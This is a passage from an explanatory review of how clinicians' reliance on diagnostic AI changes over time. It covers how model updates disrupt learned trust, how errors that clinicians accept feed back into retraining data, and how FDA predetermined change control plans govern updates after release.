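The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. In this example, the AI still helps after ten weeks, but it helps long-standing users less than new ones, and the long-standing users have become worse at working without it. A trial that compared only doctors who always had the AI with doctors who never had it would measure the global effect of +5 but would not detect either of these differences.

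The loss from habituation could mean that doctors have started to accept everything the AI suggests, or that they have grown tired of it and ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Measuring separately how often doctors accept right and wrong advice would also help, since growing overreliance should raise both rates and growing neglect should lower them.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects. Some doctors have the AI throughout, some never have it, some start at staggered times, and others stop at staggered times. Many trials instead randomly assign AI help case by case. Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives biased results if past use affects later decisions, because the AI has then already influenced the doctors who handle the cases without help, and the doctors who handle the cases with help have used it only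 part of the time.

The full design has ten groups when the trial has five periods, and crossing it with two descriptions and two kinds of behaviour would require many more. A trial of learning labels could need only seven groups if it left out the skilling effect. Four groups would use the AI from the start, one for each combination of description and behaviour. Two more would get it only for the test X-rays, one with each description, and the last would never get it. The two late-starting groups would have seen neither errors nor improvement, so any difference between them would come from the description. Comparing that difference with the same difference among doctors who had seen the AI's mistakes would also test whether a learning label makes people more forgiving.

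Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial. This assumption works when researchers choose the advice in advance, but it fails when the system learns during the trial. The AI might help new users more in week ten than in week one because the model has improved, or because the doctors or patients have changed. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a randomly chosen group of doctors a frozen copy of the first week's model throughout the trial. If the model also learned from the doctors' decisions, each group would need its own copy. Otherwise, one group's decisions could change the advice another group received.

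## What happens to reliance when an AI system is updated?

Clinicians who use an AI system for long enough learn where it tends to fail. After a few months, the emergency doctor may notice that the pneumonia detector does well on most patients but is often wrong about those with scarred lungs. The doctor then checks its output carefully for that group and accepts it more readily for everyone else. Researchers call this knowledge a *mental model* of the system. It is more useful than an overall accuracy figure because it helps the doctor decide which answers to doubt.

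An update can make a doctor's mental model of the system wrong even as it makes the system more accurate. Suppose the new version handles scarred lungs well but often misses pneumonia behind the heart. Until the doctor finds out, they will keep double-checking scarred lungs unnecessarily and will accept wrong answers about pneumonia behind the heart. Giving less weight to the system's old track record would make the doctor less sure of the system as a whole, but would not help them find the new errors.

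### Counting the new errors

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues introduced a way to measure this problem. The *compatibility* of an update is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old pneumonia detector was right about 80 of 100 X-rays and the new one is right about 85, including 72 of the original 80:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
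|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The new version is still correct on 72 of the 80 X-rays that the old version got right, so compatibility is 0.90. The update corrects 13 errors and introduces eight, so more than half of the new version's 15 errors are on X-rays where users had learned to trust the system.

A compatibility of 0.90 is only slightly higher than the 0.85 expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. In that case, the new version would correctly read 85% of the X-rays that the old one got right, just as it does overall. Even if all 15 of its errors were on X-rays that the old version got right, compatibility would still be 0.81. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the new version's accuracy.

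The score also counts every new error, although some may not matter to a particular user. A doctor who never relied on the detector for children isn't affected if the new version makes more errors on them. Bansal and colleagues call an update "locally compatible" if it introduces no errors where a given user trusted the old version. Makers with thousands of users can't track what each one trusts, so it is easier for them to aim for few new errors overall.

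### A game with a fallible assistant

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues tested whether incompatible updates harm people's decisions. Mechanical Turk workers played a game in which they judged whether each object in a series was defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended answers, which were right 80% of the time at first. Players could accept its answer or have the correct one computed at an opportunity cost.

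The true answers were random, so nobody could become good at the task itself. But Marvin's errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as being wrong about blue squares. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing. A player who always accepted would break even on average, so players could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

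Each game lasted 150 rounds. After 75, the researchers updated Marvin to be right 85% of the time. For some players, the kind of object it got wrong stayed the same. For others, that kind became narrower, for instance small blue squares instead of all blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. A third group got a version that was wrong about some objects the old one had got right.

Compatible updates improved players' scores. Players who got the incompatible update did worse than players who got no update, even though the update made the assistant more accurate. Their performance dropped after the update and then settled as they learned the new pattern.

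Under the game's payoffs, a user who knew exactly where the old version failed on the 100 X-rays would accept its 80 right answers and earn $3.20. If the user kept the same habits after the update, they would accept 72 right answers and eight wrong ones and earn $1.60. A user who learned the new version's pattern of errors perfectly would earn $3.40. The harm from an incompatible update therefore depends on how quickly users learn where the new version fails.

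Doctors might relearn more slowly than the players, who found out after every round whether they had been right. An emergency doctor may never hear what happened to a patient sent home. But unlike the players, doctors can look at the X-ray and may spot some of the new errors themselves. The researchers deliberately removed expertise from the game, so the size of the loss there is a poor guide to the loss in a clinic.

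### Training a model to keep its successes

Developers usually retrain a model without regard to which cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible such updates are by training models on 200 examples and new versions on 5,000. The models predicted whether offenders would reoffend, borrowers would default or hospital patients would die. The new version had a higher AUC in all six comparisons, but compatibility, the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

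Updates to commercial products may be more compatible than these, because few makers would release a model trained on 200 examples. The lowest score, 0.40, is also hard to interpret. It came from a model of hospital deaths whose AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77. If the old version was right about 70 of 100 patients, a compatibility of 0.40 means the new one was wrong about at least 42 of the 100. That would be a poor result for a model with an AUC of 0.77, and it may partly reflect the cut-off used to turn estimated risks into yes-or-no predictions.

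Bansal and colleagues also propose a remedy. In training, a model adjusts its weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. They add a penalty for new errors:

$$L_c = L + \lambda D$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, and $D$ is the same loss counted only on cases the old version got right. The developer chooses $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts twice as much as the same mistake on any other case.

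When the researchers increased $\lambda$, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, but further gains came with larger losses. They also tried training the new version to match the old one's probabilities, which worked less well because the new version also reproduced the old one's badly calibrated estimates.

With a strong penalty, the maker of the pneumonia detector might avoid the eight new errors but lose some of the 13 corrections. That could be worthwhile if doctors would take months to discover the new errors, but if they could learn about them in an afternoon, the more accurate version might be better for patients. Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining users is always practical, because updates can be frequent and can change a model in too many ways to summarise clearly.

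### Do users notice a change?

Users who aren't told about an update may fail to notice even a large one. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 laypeople to identify people in photographs from the American Civil War. For each photograph, a facial recognition model supplied a ranked list of possible matches, and participants decided which ones showed the same person. The researchers randomly assigned each of eight searches to either a 2017 model or a 2021 model. The older model returned an average of 378 possible matches, and the newer one returned 20.

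After every search except the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and in 62% of cases where it had not.

Updates were hard to notice partly because most searches involved a different photograph, so the results would have looked different anyway. Doctors have the same problem, since every patient is different. The participants at least knew that the model might change, because the researchers kept asking about it. A doctor with no reason to suspect an update would probably be even less likely to notice one.

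The new model still cut the time people spent on each search by 17 seconds and raised their odds of declaring a match by 46%. They behaved almost the same whether or not they believed the model had changed. People can therefore start accepting more of a system's suggestions without realising it has changed.

Accuracy improved only slightly. Participants found 62.6% of the true matches in the new model's lists, compared with 56.1% in the old model's, but were no better at avoiding false matches with the new model. These figures understate the new model's benefit because they exclude true matches that never appeared on the lists, and the old model missed more of those.

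### Announcing an update

Users who are told that an AI system has changed may still have to guess how. Mohanty and colleagues also studied ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying photographs from the war. In 2023, the site added the new model beside the old one, with a button to switch between them. The users knew that a new model was available but had no description of how it differed.

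Over two weeks, users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. They formed conflicting theories about how the models worked. Some thought the old model gave more weight to hats, and some thought it was slower, although both took the same time to return results. One user noticed that a face the old model ranked second was missing from the new model's list. The user could see this incompatible change only because the site had kept both versions.

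An announcement can also increase trust by more than the system's performance justifies. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (2024), Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves asked 300 laypeople to judge an AI's identifications of shapes or animals, some familiar, such as a circle or a cat, and others obscure or invented. The AI was right in 80% of the first ten trials, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, participants saw an apology, a denial, a promise to improve, a message that the model had been upgraded, or no message.

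Participants who read about the upgrade ended up trusting the AI about 0.7 points more on a seven-point scale than those who saw no message. They also trusted it more than they had before it started making mistakes, although it was no more accurate than it had been then. One participant assumed that an updated model would be more accurate.

The comparison between messages used questionnaire scores, so it doesn't show that the announcement made people accept more of the AI's answers. The message was also warmer than an ordinary update notice, because it acknowledged the loss of trust and expressed hope that participants could trust the AI again. Since the AI recovered in every group, the experiment can't show how people would have reacted if an announced upgrade had failed.

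Pareek and colleagues also found that people judged the AI on unfamiliar items by how it did on familiar ones. Their odds of accepting its answer about an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just been right about a familiar one. Doctors might likewise judge an updated pneumonia detector by how it handles obvious cases. If its new errors are all on faint or hidden pneumonias, its performance on the obvious ones would falsely reassure them.

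Updates can also change the reasons a system gives for its advice. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) told laypeople halfway through 30 predictions that their AI had been updated. Everyone saw the same recommendations, but the two pieces of information that the AI highlighted as its main reasons changed more for some people than for others. The size of the change had no reliable effect on how often people agreed with the AI, either in judging whether mushrooms were poisonous or in predicting whether borrowers would default.

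In the loan experiments, where participants had some idea of what mattered, reported trust tended to rise when the AI's reasons shifted from details such as the month of the loan to more sensible ones such as the borrower's credit score. It tended to fall when the shift went the other way. When the task involved mushrooms, which most people know little about, trust did not reliably change. Doctors know a great deal about X-rays, so they may be quick to distrust an updated detector that highlights an odd part of the image, even if its diagnoses are the same as before. Wang and Yin told all participants about the update, so their results don't show the effect of the announcement itself.

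### Showing what changed

People judge an update better if they see well-chosen examples of what it changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 laypeople who corrected a simulated agent as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the researchers offered participants a new version that fitted the corrections better. They warned participants that updates could make the agent worse.

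One group read a notice that the agent had been updated and automatically got the new version. The other three groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. One of these groups saw the versions on the board they had just corrected, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

When an update made the agent worse overall, participants who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, while those who saw the board they had just corrected did so 42.0% of the time. The second group probably saw the agent improve on the mistakes they had pointed out and assumed it had improved elsewhere too. They still rated their demonstrations higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

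Participants who got only the notice ended with worse agents (average score 8.11) than those who saw the largest differences (9.77). But the notice-only group also couldn't refuse an update, so the gap doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing what had changed.

An announcement and a demonstration affect different parts of a user's mental model. "The system has been updated" applies equally to every patient, so it can make a doctor more or less willing to accept advice in general. Examples of the changes can help the doctor work out which advice to accept. With the payoffs from the game with Marvin, the difference for the 100 X-rays could be large:

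| User's response to the update | Earnings |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old habits | $1.60 |
| Assumes the new version is better and accepts everything | $1.00 |
| Becomes wary and checks everything | $0.00 |
| Learns exactly where the new version fails | $3.40 |

In this example, a user who is told only that the system was updated ends up worse off, with either reaction, than one who doesn't know about the update. A more specific notice, such as a warning about pneumonia behind the heart, would partly substitute for a demonstration.

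The choice of examples can also mislead doctors about an update. The two versions of the pneumonia detector disagree on 21 of the 100 X-rays, and the new one is right about 13 of them. The update would look harmless if its maker showed only those 13, and like a mistake if it showed only the other eight. Choosing the single most striking difference, as Solomon and colleagues did, could also mislead if an update helped most patients slightly but harmed a few badly. Examples will also help less if the new errors share no pattern a doctor could recognise. Bansal and colleagues found that people learned an AI's errors more easily when the pattern was simple and consistent.

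### The missing study of clinicians

All of these experiments used laypeople, and most used artificial tasks. The ten website users had used a deployed system, but they were identifying old photographs rather than diagnosing patients. No published study seems to have had the same clinicians read cases with one version of a diagnostic AI and then with its successor.

Such a study could have radiologists use the old version until they knew its weaknesses, then randomly switch half of them to the new one. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of the update from that of extra practice. The study would need to include many more of the cases that only the new version gets wrong than doctors normally see. At a rate of eight per 100 X-rays, a radiologist who read 50 would see only about four.

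## How do clinicians and learning systems change one another over time?

Clinicians' reliance on an AI system can change over months of use even if nobody updates the system. If the system learns from the diagnoses those clinicians record, their reliance can also change the system. No published study seems to have followed both changes together, so the evidence comes from separate research on clinicians and on models.

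### Radiologists over five years

One of the longest records of clinicians working with a diagnostic AI comes from a US hospital system that adopted a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analysed 117,063 scans from before and after eight sites introduced the tool between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in only 2–3% of the scans the AI had cleared.

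During those years, the tool's maker changed its interface, connecting it more closely to the radiologists' queue and image viewer. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe its "core functionality" as consistent, but a retrained model could still fit that description. Radiologists may therefore have rejected fewer flags because the tool's advice improved. They may also have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, become used to accepting them, or feared being sued over a missed clot.

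Confirmed diagnoses would help separate these explanations by showing whether the tool raised fewer false alarms and whether radiologists accepted more false flags as well as more correct ones. The number of clots diagnosed also provides some evidence. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans, so accepting 18 percentage points more of its flags should have added about 1.9 diagnoses per 100 scans. But radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the rollout and 10.3% after it. This seems inconsistent with radiologists simply accepting flags they would once have rejected. However, the share of scans from emergency departments also rose from 56% to 75%, and this change in patients could have offset an increase in diagnoses.

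The fall from 30% to 12% may also overstate the change at the largest hospitals. Both figures are simple averages across sites, so a site with a few thousand scans counts as much as one with 47,000. The years are counted from the first launch in 2019, so the later averages include sites that had only just adopted the tool.

Some radiologists seem to have become sceptical again. Those at the 95th percentile for disagreement rejected about 65% of positive findings at first, 30% by year two and 50% by year five. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have begun to judge more independently after a period of deferring too much. Small numbers could also produce extreme rates, because the median radiologist read about five of these scans a month and would have seen only about seven flags in a full year.

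Clinicians' trust in AI advice can fall with use. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tracked 59 nurses and nine physicians through 21 short written cases. The AI's recommendation was wrong in 11 of them, and participants learned after each case whether it had been right. Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.0 to 3.2 between the first and last cases of one series, and from 4.8 to 4.3 in the other. The two series contained different cases, and only one had a time limit, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

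Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones even before the feedback, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. They didn't get better at rejecting them either, accepting the first wrong recommendation 41% of the time and the later ones 51% of the time. The later errors may have been harder to spot, but repeated feedback wasn't enough to make participants reject most of them.

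### Would clinicians notice that a system had gone wrong?

Physicians can miss an AI's mistakes even when they see every patient's outcome. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which a total of 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

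The labels were uninformative because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
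| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, so they saw what happened without it in only about three. Their ratings for this group were close to 70 in both experiments, about the same as the percentage of treated patients who recovered. They may have judged the drug mainly by those recoveries and paid little attention to the untreated patients.

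This was a hard test in some ways. A physician who treated 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other could easily see recovery rates 14 points apart by chance, so some would have had little reason to doubt the labels. Vinas and colleagues also didn't tell participants whether the AI had been validated, and they think participants probably assumed it had. The physicians had no scans, histories or test results to check the labels against. The AI was also wrong from the start, so the experiments don't show how quickly physicians would notice a good system getting worse.

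In practice, doctors often see even less. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine and learns whether it was right only if they act on a case, for instance by taking a biopsy. If they don't act, they get no result and their opinion of the machine stays the same.

Suppose an AI recommends biopsies for 100 moles that a dermatologist thinks are harmless. The dermatologist biopsies the 20 that look most worrying and finds eight cancers. Of the 80 left alone, four are also cancers. Judged by the biopsies alone, the AI appears to have been right 40% of the time, but it was right about only 12 of the 100 moles. A dermatologist who took no biopsies on the AI's advice would learn nothing about its accuracy, and could keep overruling it after it had become much better.

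De Véricourt and Gurkan show that such a person may hesitate forever, continuing to overrule the machine without ever ignoring it completely. The person may also come to believe wrongly that the machine is better than they are. Persistent overruling is therefore not necessarily a sign of algorithm aversion. In Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, Gurkan advises learning from machines "constantly, not just selectively".

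In the pulmonary embolism data, 93% of patients whose radiologist and AI disagreed had no further scan within 30 days, so most disagreements were not rechecked. Only 26 patients were rescanned after a radiologist had rejected an AI flag. The radiologist and AI agreed that 17 of them (65%) had no clot and that eight (31%) had one, though some of those eight clots may have formed after the first scan.

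Mistakes that the doctor and the AI share are even harder to notice, because a patient both have cleared usually gets no further tests.

### How accepted errors become training labels

A system that learns from its users' diagnoses can learn its own mistakes back from them. Suppose the pneumonia detector reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 100 wrong. Doctors accept 60 of the wrong answers and correct the other 40, and they make no other mistakes. The hospital's records then contain 60 wrong diagnoses, all of them the detector's errors. Measured against those records, the detector looks right 960 times: the 900 cases it really got right, plus the 60 errors that doctors accepted. If $e$ is its error rate and $a$ the share of errors that doctors accept, then

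$$\text{apparent accuracy} = 1 - e(1 - a) = 1 - 0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.96$$

The detector's real accuracy is 90%. Greater overreliance makes it look even more accurate. If its error rate rose to 15% while doctors came to accept 80% of its errors, its apparent accuracy would rise to 97%. Likewise, if the pulmonary embolism tool's maker had judged it by the radiologists' reports, the share of its positive findings that appeared correct would have risen from 70% to 88%, whatever the reason for the change.

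Retraining on such records doesn't always make a model worse. In this example, a new version that reproduced the records exactly would be 94% accurate, because it would benefit from the doctors' 40 corrections. But models don't learn perfectly. Suppose instead that every version learns only from the latest diagnoses and departs from them at random in 10% of cases. The second version would repeat most of the wrong diagnoses in the records and add errors of its own. If doctors kept accepting 60% of wrong answers, the results would be:

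| Version | Real accuracy | Apparent accuracy | Wrong diagnoses in the new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 94.1% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 82.9% | 93.2% | 10.3% |
| Eventually | 80.8% | 92.3% | 11.5% |

If doctors had grown used to the detector and accepted 80% of version 3's errors, version 3 would appear 96.6% accurate, slightly better than version 1.

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated this process with intensive care records. They built models to predict whether a patient would die within 48 hours and updated them every year over two decades of data. In most simulations they assumed the worst case, in which clinicians followed every false alarm and moved the patient to palliative care, causing the death the model had predicted. The models deteriorated, and the more complex ones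 did so faster because they could fit the wrong labels more closely.

Clinicians' corrections helped more than their number would suggest. A model that began with a 20% false alarm rate, with half its false alarms corrected at random, deteriorated less than one that began at 10% with none corrected, even though about the same number of wrong labels entered the first update in both simulations. Adam and colleagues think the random corrections helped because they covered all kinds of errors, while raising the model's alarm threshold removed only the borderline ones. But real doctors don't correct errors at random. If they rarely catch pneumonia hidden behind the heart, those errors will keep returning to the training data.

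Adam and colleagues found that the frequency of updates made little difference when they added new data to the original training data, but that frequent updates did more damage when they trained only on the most recent cases. Software for detecting corrupted labels helped little, and on one dataset none of the methods did better than chance.

Some systems could learn from reliance more directly, by treating a clinician's acceptance or rejection of advice as a sign of its quality. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes the risk with a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. Those acceptances contain almost no information, but the system treats them as endorsements. The proposed safeguards are to give early feedback little influence and to look for clinicians who accept nearly everything.

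Language models raise the same problem when hospitals file AI-drafted reports and developers later train on them. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained successive generations of models on text written by earlier ones. Within four generations, the vocabulary of the radiology reports shrank from about 12,000 words to 200, and masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. Across the experiments, the rate of false reassurance tripled to 40%. Each new generation was trained on no human-written text, which is far more extreme than a hospital where doctors edit the drafts. Mixing in real records and filtering for quality preserved much more of the variety.

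### When the prediction changes the outcome

Some predictions change the outcomes they predict, which makes them harder to check than a wrong diagnosis in the records. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant, whose predicted chance of survival is 9%. Doctors withhold a machine that would oxygenate the patient's blood because they reserve it for people with at least a 10% chance of survival. The patient dies, and a model retrained on such deaths predicts even lower survival for similar patients.

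An independent expert couldn't correct that label, because the patient did die. Good accuracy wouldn't reveal the harm either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves mathematically that a model can harm a group of patients and still distinguish well between those who do badly and those who recover.

If doctors respond to an alert and prevent the patient from deteriorating, the alert looks like a false alarm. OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023) describes a simulation of 130,000 critical care admissions in which models did worse after earlier predictions had changed patients' care.

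The best evidence on the size of this effect in a deployed system comes from CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. For *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining. They estimated that contaminated outcomes would lower the model's AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the losses would add up. Clinicians who agreed with an alert were more likely to act on it, so greater reliance could increase the contamination even when the alerts are right.

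Reliance can also make a failing model harder to detect. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) reports simulations in which clinicians treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50% and nearly nobody below it. When the model's performance decayed for high-risk patients, this treatment pattern greatly delayed detection. In another scenario, the pattern made little difference because risk had changed most among the untreated patients, who could still be monitored.

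### Keeping some evidence independent

A hospital can protect its training data by getting some diagnoses from people or tests that the AI has not influenced. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) show how much the choice of reference diagnoses can matter. They asked 51 high school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI trained on labels from the same public collection. Judged by the collection's labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A separate panel of one radiologist and two trainees considered 23 of the images too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

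The panel's labels may have been wrong in some cases, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the images. Independent labels are most useful when they come from a better test, such as a CT scan for suspected pneumonia. But if only patients whose cases look worrying get the scan, the selective-feedback problem returns, so the hospital would also need to check some patients whom both the doctor and the AI had cleared.

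Doctors could also read a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's answer, as Adam and colleagues suggest. With accurate diagnoses for just 300 randomly chosen X-rays, a hospital could estimate the pneumonia detector's 10% error rate to within about 3.4 percentage points, enough to show that its apparent accuracy of 96% was too high.

For models that predict outcomes, an early opinion isn't enough, because the prediction may still change the treatment. One solution is to withhold the output for randomly chosen patients, but *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* raises an ethical problem with this. Once a tool has become part of standard care, patients without it may be at greater risk. An alternative that doesn't require withholding output is to leave some cases out of retraining. Adam and colleagues got their best results on the intensive care data by dropping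 every case the model had predicted as positive, and Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate might help. Both methods discard some of the cases a model could learn most from.

A hospital group could instead keep one site without the AI for a time and test the AI on that site's records. The pulmonary embolism rollout created such a site by accident, because one hospital adopted the tool nearly three years after the first. Diagnoses at a site without the AI would be free of its influence, but the patients and scanners there might differ from those elsewhere. Wu and colleagues' retraining experiment showed that a model can improve at one hospital while getting worse at another, so a good result at the site without the AI would not guarantee that the model was still accurate where doctors were using it.

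## What do approval rules require when medical AI changes after release?

Regulators authorise a medical device based on evidence about the version its maker tested. Once the maker retrains a pneumonia detector, that evidence describes a model doctors no longer use. Regulators therefore usually require a new application before each significant change. This is manageable for a scanner redesigned every few years, but a system that learned from every case would keep changing after each approval, so the easiest way to comply was to freeze the model.

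Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) described the "update problem" facing regulators in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*. A regulator can either authorise only the version it has seen, which gives up the benefits of learning, or authorise a system that will later change in untested ways. Locking a model does not prevent changes in patients and data, which they counted among the main risks. They recommended monitoring systems continuously and putting less effort into advance plans for future changes. The FDA nevertheless built its approach around such plans.

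### Change control plans in the United States

Under the 510(k) route, which most AI devices take, the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker must file again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA authorises together with the device, exempts the changes it lists from this new filing.

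The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper. It authorised the first as early as 2020, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote the plans into law in December 2022. They are optional, as officials explained in the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

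FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. It recommends a plan with the same three parts as the edition it replaced, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August edition also covers labelling, the changes that still need an application, and example scenarios, all of which the 2024 edition already covered in detail.

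In the *description of modifications*, the maker lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. "Retrain the model to raise sensitivity from 85% to 90%" could qualify, but "improve the model" would be too vague.

The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The test data must stay separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If it compared only with the previous version and allowed each update to lose one percentage point of sensitivity, the device could lose ten points over ten updates. If a new version fails its tests and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside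 the plan, it must record the failure and leave that change out.

The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Two changes that are harmless separately could cause problems together, for instance if one makes the pneumonia detector more sensitive and the other extends it to scanners that produce noisier images.

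The FDA's checklist for the protocol also touches on the problem of accepted errors becoming training labels. If clinicians' judgements serve as the correct answers, the FDA asks what information those clinicians had. It also asks whether errors in the reference diagnoses are likely to coincide with the AI's. A maker would struggle to answer either question reassuringly if it had tested its detector against diagnoses that doctors made with the detector's help.

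FDA guidance is advisory, so a maker can propose another way to meet the law. But if a maker departs from an authorised plan, its device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

### Automatic changes and changes at one site

A plan has to specify whether each change will be manual or automatic. A manual change is one that a person reviews or decides whether to release, while in an automatic change, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, the software updates itself. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and suggests that makers set limits on them. For example, a pneumonia detector might adjust its own alarm threshold, but only within a range the maker had already tested.

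The plan must also specify whether a change will apply everywhere or only at certain sites. For local changes, the maker describes the conditions that justify them. This makes possible the site-specific retraining that Wu and colleagues found unavailable under the 510(k) rules in 2024. A doctor who worked at two hospitals could then encounter two versions of the same product, so the FDA recommends that the labelling include site-specific changes.

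The plan also states how often updates are expected. This can range from once a year or less, which the FDA describes as "primarily 'locked'", to continuous change during use. The same rules therefore cover both static systems that occasionally get a new version and fully adaptive ones.

### An imaging device under a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks hospital patients' chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The maker has an authorised plan to retrain the software to raise its sensitivity and to make it work with more X-ray machines.

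The maker collects new X-rays as the protocol specifies, then retrains and tests the model. Sensitivity reaches the target, and performance on the new machines is statistically equivalent to that on the old ones. The maker updates the labelling, documents the change in its quality system and releases the new version without another FDA review.

Next, the maker uses the same X-rays to train the software to detect pneumothorax. The new function is as sensitive and specific as the old one, but the plan did not include it, so the maker needs a new application. The FDA draws the line in similar places for other hypothetical devices:

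| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use on smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for a subgroup of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

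A version of the skin lesion software made for patients needs an application because a new kind of user brings new risks. The same clinicians can also use a product differently after an update, but that alone would not put the update outside the plan.

In the feeding tube example, an update could raise the software's sensitivity as planned and still leave more misplaced tubes unnoticed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a misplaced tube. The original software flags 40 of them, and radiologists find eight of the other 10, so two go unnoticed. The retrained version flags 45, which raises sensitivity from 80% to 90%. If radiologists now look less carefully at unflagged images and find only two of the remaining five, three tubes go unnoticed.

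The FDA's short example contains no test with radiologists. However, the agency's checklist covers whether testing on a database is enough or users need to interact with the device, and how a change might affect clinical usability. A reviewer could therefore request evidence about clinicians' behaviour in a particular case, but the guidance does not make such evidence a standard part of a plan.

An incompatible update could also go unnoticed because it meets the sensitivity target. The new version might flag 45 misplaced tubes by finding all 10 that the old one missed but missing five that it caught. One question in the checklist is whether the maker will run data from earlier patients, if available, through the new model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences. Doing so would show exactly which answers had changed. The FDA presents this as something to consider and expects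 that some of its questions will not apply to every device.

### What makers tell users

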